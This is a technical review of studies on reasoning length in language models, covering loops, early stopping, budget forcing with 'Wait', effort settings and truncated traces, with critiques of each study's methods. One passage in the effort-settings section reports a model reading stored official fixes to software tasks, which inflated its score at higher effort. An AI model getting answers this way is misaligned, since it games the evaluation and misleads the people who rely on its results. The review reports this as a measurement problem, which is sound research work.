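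Truncation can't be the whole explanation. Hassid and colleagues excluded unfinished responses, and the longest of those that remained were still the least accurate.

### Repetition loops

Some responses reach the limit because the model repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) count a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appears at least 20 times. They tested models on AIME problems at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Higher temperatures removed most loops.

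A few looping responses can produce a large gap in average length between incorrect and correct answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 responses, 70 are correct and 30 are incorrect. All are 8,000 tokens long except 5 of the incorrect ones, which loop until they reach a limit of 32,000. The incorrect responses then average 12,000 tokens, 4,000 more than the correct ones, although length is unrelated to correctness in the other 95.

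Models usually seem to start looping after they are already stuck. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a model at an impasse often restates the same ideas in different words before it begins to repeat itself exactly. For most models that Pipis and colleagues tested, harder problems also led to more loops. In one case, they took the text that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B, the larger model it had learned from, continue from there. The larger model made substantial progress, so it was still possible to move forward from that text, though the small model had not done so.

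The effect of loops depends on the model and the task. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark to provoke loops, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of it but on only 2 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the benchmark and on none of the AIME problems. Loops could therefore explain much of the gap for a small model at a low temperature, but probably little of it for a strong model under normal settings. An evaluator can check this by removing the looping responses and recalculating the gap.

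### Stopping once an answer seems settled

Incorrect responses can be longer than correct ones even if every round of reasoning helps, because the model stops once it finds the answer. Suppose that each round has a 30% chance of finding the answer, and that after 10 rounds without success the model gives up and guesses wrongly. It is then right 97% of the time. Correct responses average 3 rounds, while every incorrect response takes 10. Yet limiting the model to 5 rounds would reduce its accuracy to 83%.

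In practice, a model doesn't know when it has found the right answer, but it may stop when it becomes confident. If $s_t$ is its confidence after $t$ tokens and $\lambda$ is a threshold, the rule is to stop at

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t > \lambda\}$$

*Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes a rule for software that monitors a model and ends its reasoning when confidence reaches a threshold. Its example is a question the model can't solve, on which confidence fluctuates but never reaches the threshold. If confidence is a reasonable guide to correctness, the rule will make wrong answers longer than right ones.

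Without intervention, models loosely follow a similar rule. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) finds that a model tends to be confident about ending a chain of reasoning when it was confident in the steps that led there. But models don't stop as soon as they reach the correct answer. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) took correct traces from three open models and requested an answer after every step. On average, the correct answer first appeared about a third of the way through, and much of the rest was checking and restating the conclusion. Confidence is also an imperfect guide, since Hosseini and colleagues found that it tends to rise over time even in responses that end up wrong.

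An experimenter could rule out this explanation by choosing when the model stops without regard to how well its reasoning is going. For example, they could take all the responses still running at 5,000 tokens, let a random half continue, and make the model answer immediately in the rest. If the half that continued is more accurate, the reasoning after 5,000 tokens helped, even if the longest responses are still the least accurate.

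### Abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues asked whether length stands in for something more specific, namely the time a model spends on approaches that it later gives up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. From this they calculated

$$\text{failed-step fraction} = \frac{\text{steps in abandoned branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

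A model can abandon correct steps and keep wrong ones. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any steps has a failed-step fraction of zero.

Among responses to the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction tended to be more accurate, for all ten models and in both mathematics and science. Accuracy was less consistently related to length or to the share of the text that a model spent reviewing earlier steps. Most models were more accurate when they reviewed less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate on mathematics when it reviewed more.

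Like length, the amount of review and the failed-step fraction predicted accuracy most consistently on the harder mathematics problems, the top three of six levels. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models were more accurate when their traces were longer or contained more review. But wherever the failed-step fraction correlated significantly with accuracy, at any level in either subject, a lower fraction went with higher accuracy.

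The team then used each measure to choose one of 64 responses to each question. Picking the response with the lowest failed-step fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% over a random choice on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, and it also helped every model on the science questions. Picking the shortest response helped less, and it didn't help GPT-oss-120B on AIME.

This isn't causal evidence, although Feng and colleagues call it that. They intervened only on which response to submit and left every trace as the model had written it. Any good predictor of correctness would pass this test, whether or not it affects correctness. In the two-start example, picking short responses works well even though the extra rounds only help.

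Their other experiment did change the traces. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B and located the first and last abandoned branches in each. They cut the trace off at the end of the branch and had the model continue it eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

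| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the dead-end branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Each comparison kept the question, the model and all the text before the branch the same, so neither difficulty nor earlier confusion can explain the difference. The dead end itself therefore made failure more likely, even after the model had abandoned it. Correlation alone couldn't show this, because a model that writes a long dead end might have failed anyway.

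For DeepSeek-R1, replacing the failed attempt with a summary helped nearly as much as deleting it, so the harm seems to come from having the whole attempt in the context. For GPT-oss-120B at the first branch, a summary recovered less than a fifth of the gain from deletion. Merely mentioning the failed idea apparently caused most of the harm there, which is hard to explain by length.

The experiment is limited evidence against long reasoning. It used only incorrect traces, where harmful branches should be most common. In a trace that ends correctly, an abandoned attempt may have ruled out a plausible mistake, and deleting it could lower accuracy. The edit also shortened only the text that the model continued from, and the continuation had no token limit. The result therefore supports removing dead ends but doesn't show that a shorter finished response would be better.

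### Wrong traces at equal length

If long traces fail because of what they contain, correct and incorrect traces of the same length should differ in content. Lee and colleagues sorted 960 of the Nemotron model's traces into five groups by length. In every group but the longest, incorrect traces recalculated the same numbers at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of correct ones. In the shortest group, the rate was 14.6 per 100 words for incorrect traces and 4.9 for correct ones. But each group mixes different problems, so some of the recalculation may be a response to harder problems.

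Other apparent signs of trouble turn out to reflect length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500. The count separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.807, but adjusting for length lowered it to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) adjusts for both length and question and finds that the signs vary by task. Wrong answers contained more hedging on one task, while on another they contained more repeated phrases, with no reliable difference in hedging.

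Backtracking, in which a model retracts or redoes earlier work, isn't by itself a sign of failure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 AIME problems. Over 90% of correct traces included clear backtracking, and it typically began earlier than in incorrect traces, after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems. But in the last twentieth of a trace, backtracking on the 2024 problems was about five times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones, and it tended to come in clusters.

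Late backtracking could be another effect of when the model stops, rather than a cause of wrong answers. If a model stops once its answer seems settled, most of its correct traces will have little backtracking near the end, while a trace that the token limit cuts off may end in the middle of a search.

In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to label each sentence in 500 reasoning traces from five open models by its function, then used the labels to predict whether each trace was correct. A large share of exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer, ahead of total length. Traces were more often correct when the model followed exploration by assessing its progress or analyzing the problem again, and less often correct when it went straight to verifying or answering. Because the analysis doesn't compare responses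 to the same question, harder problems may account for some of the exploration. Still, it suggests that the problem is exploration the model never resolves, which a limit on length would only cut short.

### Choosing short responses and shortening all of them

A within-question gap is still useful for choosing between responses. In the two-start example, suppose the model answers twice and we keep the shorter response. Three times out of four, at least one response starts soundly, and the shorter one is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise both start badly, and the shorter one is right 40% of the time. Overall accuracy rises from 65% to 77.5% because the second sample gives the model another chance at a sound start. If the model instead answers once and has to stop thinking immediately after a bad start, accuracy falls from 65% to 50% because it can no longer recover.

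Selecting shorter responses doesn't always improve accuracy. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tried keeping only the traces below a certain length. On AIME 2024, a limit of 12,000 words raised accuracy among the remaining traces from 73.2% to 80.6%, but a limit of 8,000 lowered it to 71.9%. On AIME 2025, the 8,000-word limit lowered it from 64.5% to 54.4%. These figures pool different problems, so they don't rule out choosing the shorter of two responses to the same problem. They do show that a cutoff that discards failures at one length can discard successes at another. If wrong answers to a question tend to be longer than right ones, that justifies preferring the shorter of two responses when nothing else distinguishes them, but it can't justify a length limit or penalty that applies to every response.

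## Forcing a model to think longer

An experimenter can lengthen a model's reasoning by not letting it stop. This avoids the main weakness of comparing finished responses, because the experimenter chooses which traces get longer, regardless of whether the model was having difficulty with the problem. If accuracy rises, the model was probably stopping too early. If accuracy falls, the cause is either the extra thinking or the method used to force it.

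### Budget forcing

The usual method is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025). A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker and then writes its answer. Budget forcing intervenes at that marker:

1. The model reasons until it produces the end marker.
2. The software removes the marker and adds a word such as "Wait".
3. The model continues from there, usually by checking or redoing its work.
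4. After a chosen number of repetitions, the software lets the marker stand and the model answers.

The software can also shorten a trace by inserting the marker itself once the trace reaches a set number of tokens.

The team tried this on s1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Forcing s1 to continue raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened after about six forced continuations, when the model tended to fall into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether models trained by reinforcement learning would keep improving beyond that point.

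Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that s1's curve of accuracy against length comes mostly from shortening the model's reasoning traces. The curve starts with traces cut to a few hundred tokens, so most of its rise reflects the accuracy the model loses when it has to answer early. Lengthening the traces by inserting "Wait" had a much less regular effect. Accuracy was fairly steady for the first three insertions, rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem.

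Wu also added "Wait" twice to the responses of four other models on AIME 2024. The three that weren't dedicated reasoning models gained between 1.7 and 3.3 points, or about one problem. The fourth, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, stayed at 77.8%. It kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and after the second "Wait" it repeated its previous response word for word more than half the time. Repeating a response makes it longer without adding any thinking, so it isn't surprising that accuracy didn't improve.

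### A rise, then a fall

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the method much further in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

In their main set-up, they added "Wait" each time the model tried to stop, up to a chosen number of times, with no limit on length except the model's maximum of about 32,000 tokens. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model normally used 385 tokens and was right 82.2% of the time. Forcing it to an average of about 1,100 tokens raised accuracy to 87.3%, but forcing it to an average of 15,980 lowered accuracy to 70.3%. On MATH-500, the same model started at 83.2% with an average of 2,657 tokens, gained about 1.5 points at 4,983 tokens, and fell to 78.3% at 16,109. Accuracy also rose early and then declined for the other models and on AIME.

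In one example of the decline, a man buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The model has to calculate his profit. It correctly answered \$70,000 at first and after 5,000 tokens of forced thinking, but after 12,000 tokens it answered −\$10,000.

In another set-up, Ghosal and colleagues gave every trace one of seven exact budgets, from 256 to 16,384 tokens. They kept adding "Wait" until the trace reached the budget, then ended it and asked for an answer. Accuracy again declined as the budget grew. This result is harder to interpret because an exact budget can run out in the middle of a calculation. Asked to simplify √242, a model with 256 tokens correctly answered 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it was factorizing 242 again when the budget ran out just after "2 ×", and it answered 2. That error comes from the interruption at least as much as from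 the length. A set-up that required a minimum number of tokens avoided exact cut-offs, and accuracy still rose and then fell.

The team also compared forced thinking with using the same number of tokens for separate attempts. On GSM8K, 16,000 tokens is enough for about 40 traces of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's normal length. Taking the majority answer from independent traces raised accuracy by 10.1 points over a single normal trace, whereas forcing one trace to 16,000 tokens lowered it by 11.8 points. This is a good reason not to use a large number of tokens on repeated "Waits", but it doesn't show that the 385 tokens in a normal trace are too many.

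### If thinking only spread the answers out

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve with a simple statistical model, in which extra thinking makes a model's answers more varied without making them better. They treat an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with center $\mu_\pi$ and spread (standard deviation) $\sigma_\pi$. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with center $\mu_r$ and spread $\sigma_r$, so answers near $\mu_r$ earn the most. If $d$ is the distance between the two centers and $s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$, the expected reward is

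$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$$

The exponential factor grows as the answers spread out, because more of them reach the region around $\mu_r$. The fraction in front shrinks, because the answers also spread to everywhere else. Suppose the centers are 2 apart and the reward has a spread of 0.5:

| Spread of the answers | Fraction | Exponential | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
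| 1 | 0.357 | 0.202 | 0.072 |
| 1.94 | 0.199 | 0.608 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.884 | 0.088 |

The expected reward is highest when $s^2$ equals $d^2$, which is 4 here, so the best spread of the answers is about 1.94. If the two centers coincide, spreading the answers out can only lower the reward.

This reproduces the rise and the fall, and Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion. But the statistical model holds the center of the answers fixed, so it assumes that thinking doesn't improve them. Letting the center move can also produce a rise. If extra thinking brought the center from a distance of 2 to 1 and left the spread at 1, the expected reward would rise from 0.072 to 0.239. A later fall could then come from the center moving away again, so we can't tell from the shape of the accuracy curve which account is right.

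They support this by showing that the answers became more varied. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers from the extended trace and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they diverge. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, and then to 3.0 as accuracy declined.

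This entropy measure probably picks up differences in wording as well as disagreement about the answer. At an entropy of 3.0 on MATH-500, the model was still right 78.3% of the time. If entropy measured only disagreement, the wrong fifth of its responses would have to be scattered over more than a thousand different answers to each question. Even then, an increase in entropy would show only that the answers had spread out, not whether they had become better or worse. A more direct check would be to sample many answers to each question before and after forcing and see whether the most common answer changes, which it shouldn't if the extra thinking only adds spread.

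"Illusion" is also a strong word for the early gains. When accuracy on GSM8K rises from 82.2% to 87.3%, a user who asks for one answer gets the right one more often. That gain is real whether the model reasoned better or merely varied its answers more, though the difference matters for explaining it.

### Forty forced revisions

A change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted how often forced thinking changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

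They first examined responses whose length varied naturally. They took five responses to each question from DeepSeek-R1, three smaller models distilled from it, an early version of QwQ, and LIMO, another model that learned to reason by imitation. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME, the Olympiad collection Omni-MATH and GPQA-Diamond. They ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest and computed accuracy for each rank. The longest responses were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy differed much less. It didn't rise consistently with length, and on AIME and Omni-MATH it sometimes fell. Correct responses were shorter on average than incorrect ones for every model, and the difference was larger for weaker models.

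They varied the token limit on AIME to check whether it was causing this. Limits below 16,000 tokens reduced accuracy considerably, but raising the limit above 16,000 made little difference. Since their other experiments allowed 32,000 tokens, truncation was probably not the main cause.

Uses of "wait" rose almost in proportion to response length, so the team suspected that self-revision was the problem. To test this, they forced the models through 40 more rounds of self-revision on AIME. After each round, they removed the model's final answer and added either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned the higher probability as the next word. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. For LIMO and the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it rose at first and then fluctuated, with no further benefit after about 10 rounds.

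Every model turned wrong answers into right ones at a rate below 10%. QwQ and the smallest distilled model changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than the reverse, which explains their decline. The larger distilled models mostly kept their answers, including wrong ones at least 70% of the time. QwQ kept its wrong answers only 32% of the time, so it often replaced one wrong answer with another.

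Whether another round pays off also depends on how accurate the model already is. If a model starts with accuracy $p$, repairs a share $a$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

Suppose a round of forced thinking corrects 8% of a model's wrong answers and makes 4% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but falls by 2.8 points if it starts at 90%, because there are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Forced thinking can therefore raise accuracy on a hard benchmark and lower it on an easy one, even if these two rates are the same on both. Reporting both rates is more informative than reporting accuracy alone.

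### What an inserted "Wait" does to the model

The main objection to these experiments is that they put the model in a situation that did not occur in training. A model tends to write "wait" where something looks doubtful, but budget forcing inserts it after the model has reached a conclusion and tried to stop, whether or not anything is wrong. The word may then act as a false hint that there is a mistake. After ten or twenty insertions, the whole trace probably looks unlike anything from training.

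Reinforcement learning makes this more of a problem. During training, the model decides where each trace ends, unless the trace hits the limit, and the reward depends on the answer it gives there. Training never scores what the model would have written if it had been kept from finishing, so it doesn't directly make those continuations useful. A model could learn to use 5,000 tokens well and still make poor use of 5,000 more that it is forced to write. Wu similarly distinguishes length that a model acquires through reinforcement learning from length that an experimenter imposes.

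Even if "Wait" were perfectly natural, the results could not show whether training had made the model's reasoning too long. Suppose training has lengthened a model's average trace from 1,000 tokens to 5,000. Forcing the model to continue to 10,000 tests only the tokens after its normal stopping point. Accuracy could fall there even if all 4,000 tokens that training added were necessary.

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, tested how much the inserted word matters. They gave each of the three distilled models used by Ghosal and colleagues a new token that served only to replace the end marker and make the model continue. They used GRPO to train only the vector of numbers that represents this token, so any advantage over "Wait" comes from how the model is told to continue. The table shows accuracy, in percent, with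 up to three forced continuations.

| Model and benchmark | No forcing | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 90.0 |

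The learned token did better than "Wait" in all six cases, and for the Llama model on GSM8K it more than doubled the gain. So a test that uses "Wait" can underestimate what a model could do with more thinking. On AIME, neither token helped the two Qwen models much, perhaps partly because of the 9,216-token limit. Fatemi and colleagues found that incorrect AIME traces from these two models average more than 14,000 tokens, so many traces would have hit the limit before the model tried to stop, leaving nothing for either token to replace.

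Ringel and colleagues also found that the grading method can reverse the result. Under a strict grader that accepted answers only in the required format, "Wait" appeared to lower the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a language model checked the answers that the strict grader couldn't parse, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. Forcing had made the model less likely to format its answer properly, and the strict grader marked badly formatted answers wrong. Strict grading favored the learned token, because its training also rewarded correct formatting. Before attributing a decline under forcing to overthinking, an evaluator should check how many answers the grader couldn't parse.

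A model's training also affects how it responds to "Wait". *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares differently trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A version trained with the paper's own method handled two, four or six insertions better than the others, though its accuracy dipped at eight. A version trained on its own correct solutions got worse throughout. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, likewise reports that budget forcing helps in some cases but not others.

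Despite this objection, the declines show that these models can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one when asked to look again, and that repeated "Waits" are a poor use of tokens. But most of the models learned their long traces by imitation, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long reasoning that a model develops through reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing successive versions of a model during such training.

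### Effort settings

Many commercial models have a setting for reasoning effort, such as low, medium, high or max. Because the developer prepares the model for these levels, a long response at high effort should be closer to the model's training than one extended by adding "Wait". The experimenter also sets the level before the model responds, so the model's confusion can't affect which level is chosen. However, the setting can also change things other than length, such as which tools the model uses and how often it checks its work.

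Raising reasoning effort from the lowest levels usually helps, although not for every model. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measures how well models agree with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, then improved little at higher levels. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 0.713 to 0.782 at medium effort and then leveled off. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 did worse at low effort than with no reasoning, but recovered at higher levels.

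At the upper levels, the results are more mixed. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of software tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the meaning of a word in context. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), models analyze data from particle physics, and in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), they predict how measurements will rank a set of items. Each found at least one model that scored lower at a higher setting:

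| Source | Model | Settings | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | high, xhigh | 76 of 89 tasks | 73 of 89 tasks |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | low, high | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* | Grok 4.3 | low, high | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| *HEP-Ex-Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | high, max | 49% of expert score | 38% of expert score |
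| *Science Prediction Universe* | Astra | medium, max | 0.022 higher | 0.022 lower |

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. At the higher setting, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks it had solved at the lower one and solved five it had failed. If losses and gains were equally likely, at least eight of the 13 changes would be losses 29% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level. When they repeated runs on another benchmark, they found that models failed previously solved tasks about as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 5.5 had three sessions at each level, and its scores at medium effort ranged from 8% to 89%. The difference for Astra, a model from OpenAI, is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

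Gemini's decline on *CaveBench* is harder to dismiss, since it gave 15 fewer correct answers out of 200. On the same questions, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%. The paper suggests that higher effort can lead a model to consider more details in an image, including some it misreads, which adds errors to its reasoning. This would most hurt a model that often misreads images. But more effort doesn't always hurt weaker models. On word meanings, GPT-5 Nano improved from 77.0% to 84.3%, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 gained only 0.6 points.

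The highest setting sometimes helps. It improved GPT-5.5's results on *OckBench*, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index of benchmarks at max effort but ties with its rivals at xhigh.

A higher score at higher effort doesn't always reflect better reasoning, either. Sun and colleagues found that the project's stored history contained the official fixes for one set of software tasks. GPT-5.6-sol read the relevant fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of effort had come from finding the answer.

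None of these comparisons shows a decline as large as the 17 points that Ghosal and colleagues measured between the peak and the longest traces on GSM8K. This fits the objection that forcing itself does some of the harm, but their longest traces were also extended much further, to about 41 times the model's normal length. Astra's runs at max effort took only about 4.8 times as long as at medium. When Ghosal and colleagues lengthened the same traces to about three times normal, accuracy rose. Moderate lengthening may therefore do little harm with either method, and the effort results don't show how accurate a commercial model would be at 40 times its usual length.

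At max effort, Astra produced its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through a run, and that draft was already as accurate as the ranking it finally submitted. In most runs it then revised the draft, but its changes were no more likely to be improvements than random swaps of similar items. Nearly everything after the first draft was therefore wasteful overthinking, and it occurred in a current model at a setting its developer provides. Testing whether Astra needed all the work that led to the draft would require making its reasoning shorter.

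## Cutting the reasoning short

An experimenter can shorten a model's reasoning by stopping the trace partway through and asking for an answer. Unlike forced thinking, this tests the tokens before the model's usual stopping point, including any that training added. It also applies the definition of useful computation almost directly.

### Stopping at successive points

The test usually has four steps:

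1. The model writes a complete trace and answers.
2. The experimenter divides the trace into steps, for example at line breaks.
3. At the end of each step, the software cuts the trace, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer. A cut before the first step shows how well the model does with no trace at all.
4. The experimenter plots accuracy against the position of the cut.

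In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of overthinking using the first correct point, the earliest point at which the model gives the right answer if its reasoning is cut off. Reasoning past that point is wasteful if the final answer is also right, and harmful if the final answer is wrong, because the model could have answered correctly by stopping earlier.

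Reasoning can be wasteful on most responses and harmful on a few, and still help overall. Suppose an experimenter cuts 100 responses at 1,000 tokens and also lets each one finish:

| Answer at the cut | Final answer | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 |

The later tokens were wasted on 65 responses that were already right at the cut and stayed right, and they turned 5 right answers wrong. Stopping every response at the cut would still lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. Someone who already knew the right answers could stop only the 70 responses that were right at the cut, let the rest continue, and reach 85%. Studies of overthinking tend to stress the waste and the 5 points lost, but the claim about average accuracy depends on the net gain of 10 points from letting every response finish.

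### Accuracy at different budgets

*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) cut the traces of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 at several budgets. It also tested compressed copies of the model, because the paper studies how well the model reasons after compression to about two bits per weight. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the original and one compressed copy.

| Thinking tokens allowed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000, no forced answer |
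|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Compressed copy | 42.2 | 43.6 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 39.0 |

The original model's accuracy rose by 15.8 points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, which means it solved 79 more of the 500 problems. The compressed copy's accuracy peaked at 4,000 tokens and then fell. In a separate test, the copy finished only about 70% of its traces, while the original finished 99%, so many of the copy's late tokens probably came from reasoning that was making no progress.

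Removing the trace altogether has a larger effect. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 963 questions to six open models (GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 thinking models and three R1-Distill models). Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

| Benchmark | No thinking | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1 | 67.2 |
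| MATH-500 | 69.1 | 94.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8 | 62.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 71.8 |

With a reasoning trace, the models were twice as accurate overall and five times as accurate on AIME. But they could already solve more than two-thirds of the MATH-500 problems without one, so most of their reasoning on that benchmark could not have changed the result.

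Longer reasoning also helps on tasks other than exam questions. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of AI agents in a game where they have to agree on what to do about a bomb. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 games with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. In games where several actions had to stay correct as the bomb changed, success rose from 8.3% without thinking to 50.0% with unlimited thinking.

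A token limit is a fair test of shorter reasoning only if the model can still give an answer after reaching the limit. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), halving the limit from 32,000 to 16,000 tokens lowered Qwen-3.6-Plus's accuracy on AIME from 56.7% to 10.0%. Its responses averaged 15,472 tokens under the lower limit, so most of them probably reached it, and much of the drop may come from responses that were cut off before giving an answer. Gemini-3-Flash, which used about half as many tokens, scored 93.3% under both limits.

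In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the token budget at which accuracy stops rising. They tested 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens, on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The s1 model's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 47.6%, then fell to 45.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the R1 model peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and ended at 53.1%. For MATH-500, they put the peak at about 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,000 on the hardest.

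Despite the paper's title, the rises in accuracy are much larger than the falls. The falls are also weak evidence about ordinary reasoning, because the team used budget forcing, so the largest budgets test forced thinking as well as cutting. Some of the figures can't be right. With one deterministic answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy has to be a multiple of 1.67 points, which 55.8% is not. From 12,000 tokens onward, the paper reports 79 right answers lost and 24 gained, a net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems, yet accuracy falls by only 0.9 points. The counts of lost answers are therefore unusable, though the general shape of the curve is plausible.

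### How early the right answer appears

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary reasoning in 1,880 correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a Qwen3 thinking model. On GSM8K and MATH-500, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after the first correct point. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, only the first step was necessary in at least half of the traces.

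A single step can hardly contain the solution to a competition problem. The model could probably have answered from the question alone, but Zhai and colleagues didn't test this by cutting before the first step. Guan and colleagues' results on MATH-500 without thinking suggest that models can often do this. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial traces to GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, the share of removable steps fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3's traces, it fell from about 91% to between 31% and 34%. They attribute this large drop to Qwen3's familiarity with its own writing style, but Qwen3 could also be better than GPT-4o-mini at solving these problems unaided.

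Harder problems required more of the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 first reached a correct answer after an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 19.0 steps on the hardest. Even on the hardest problems, 46% to 85% of the steps could be removed, depending on the model.

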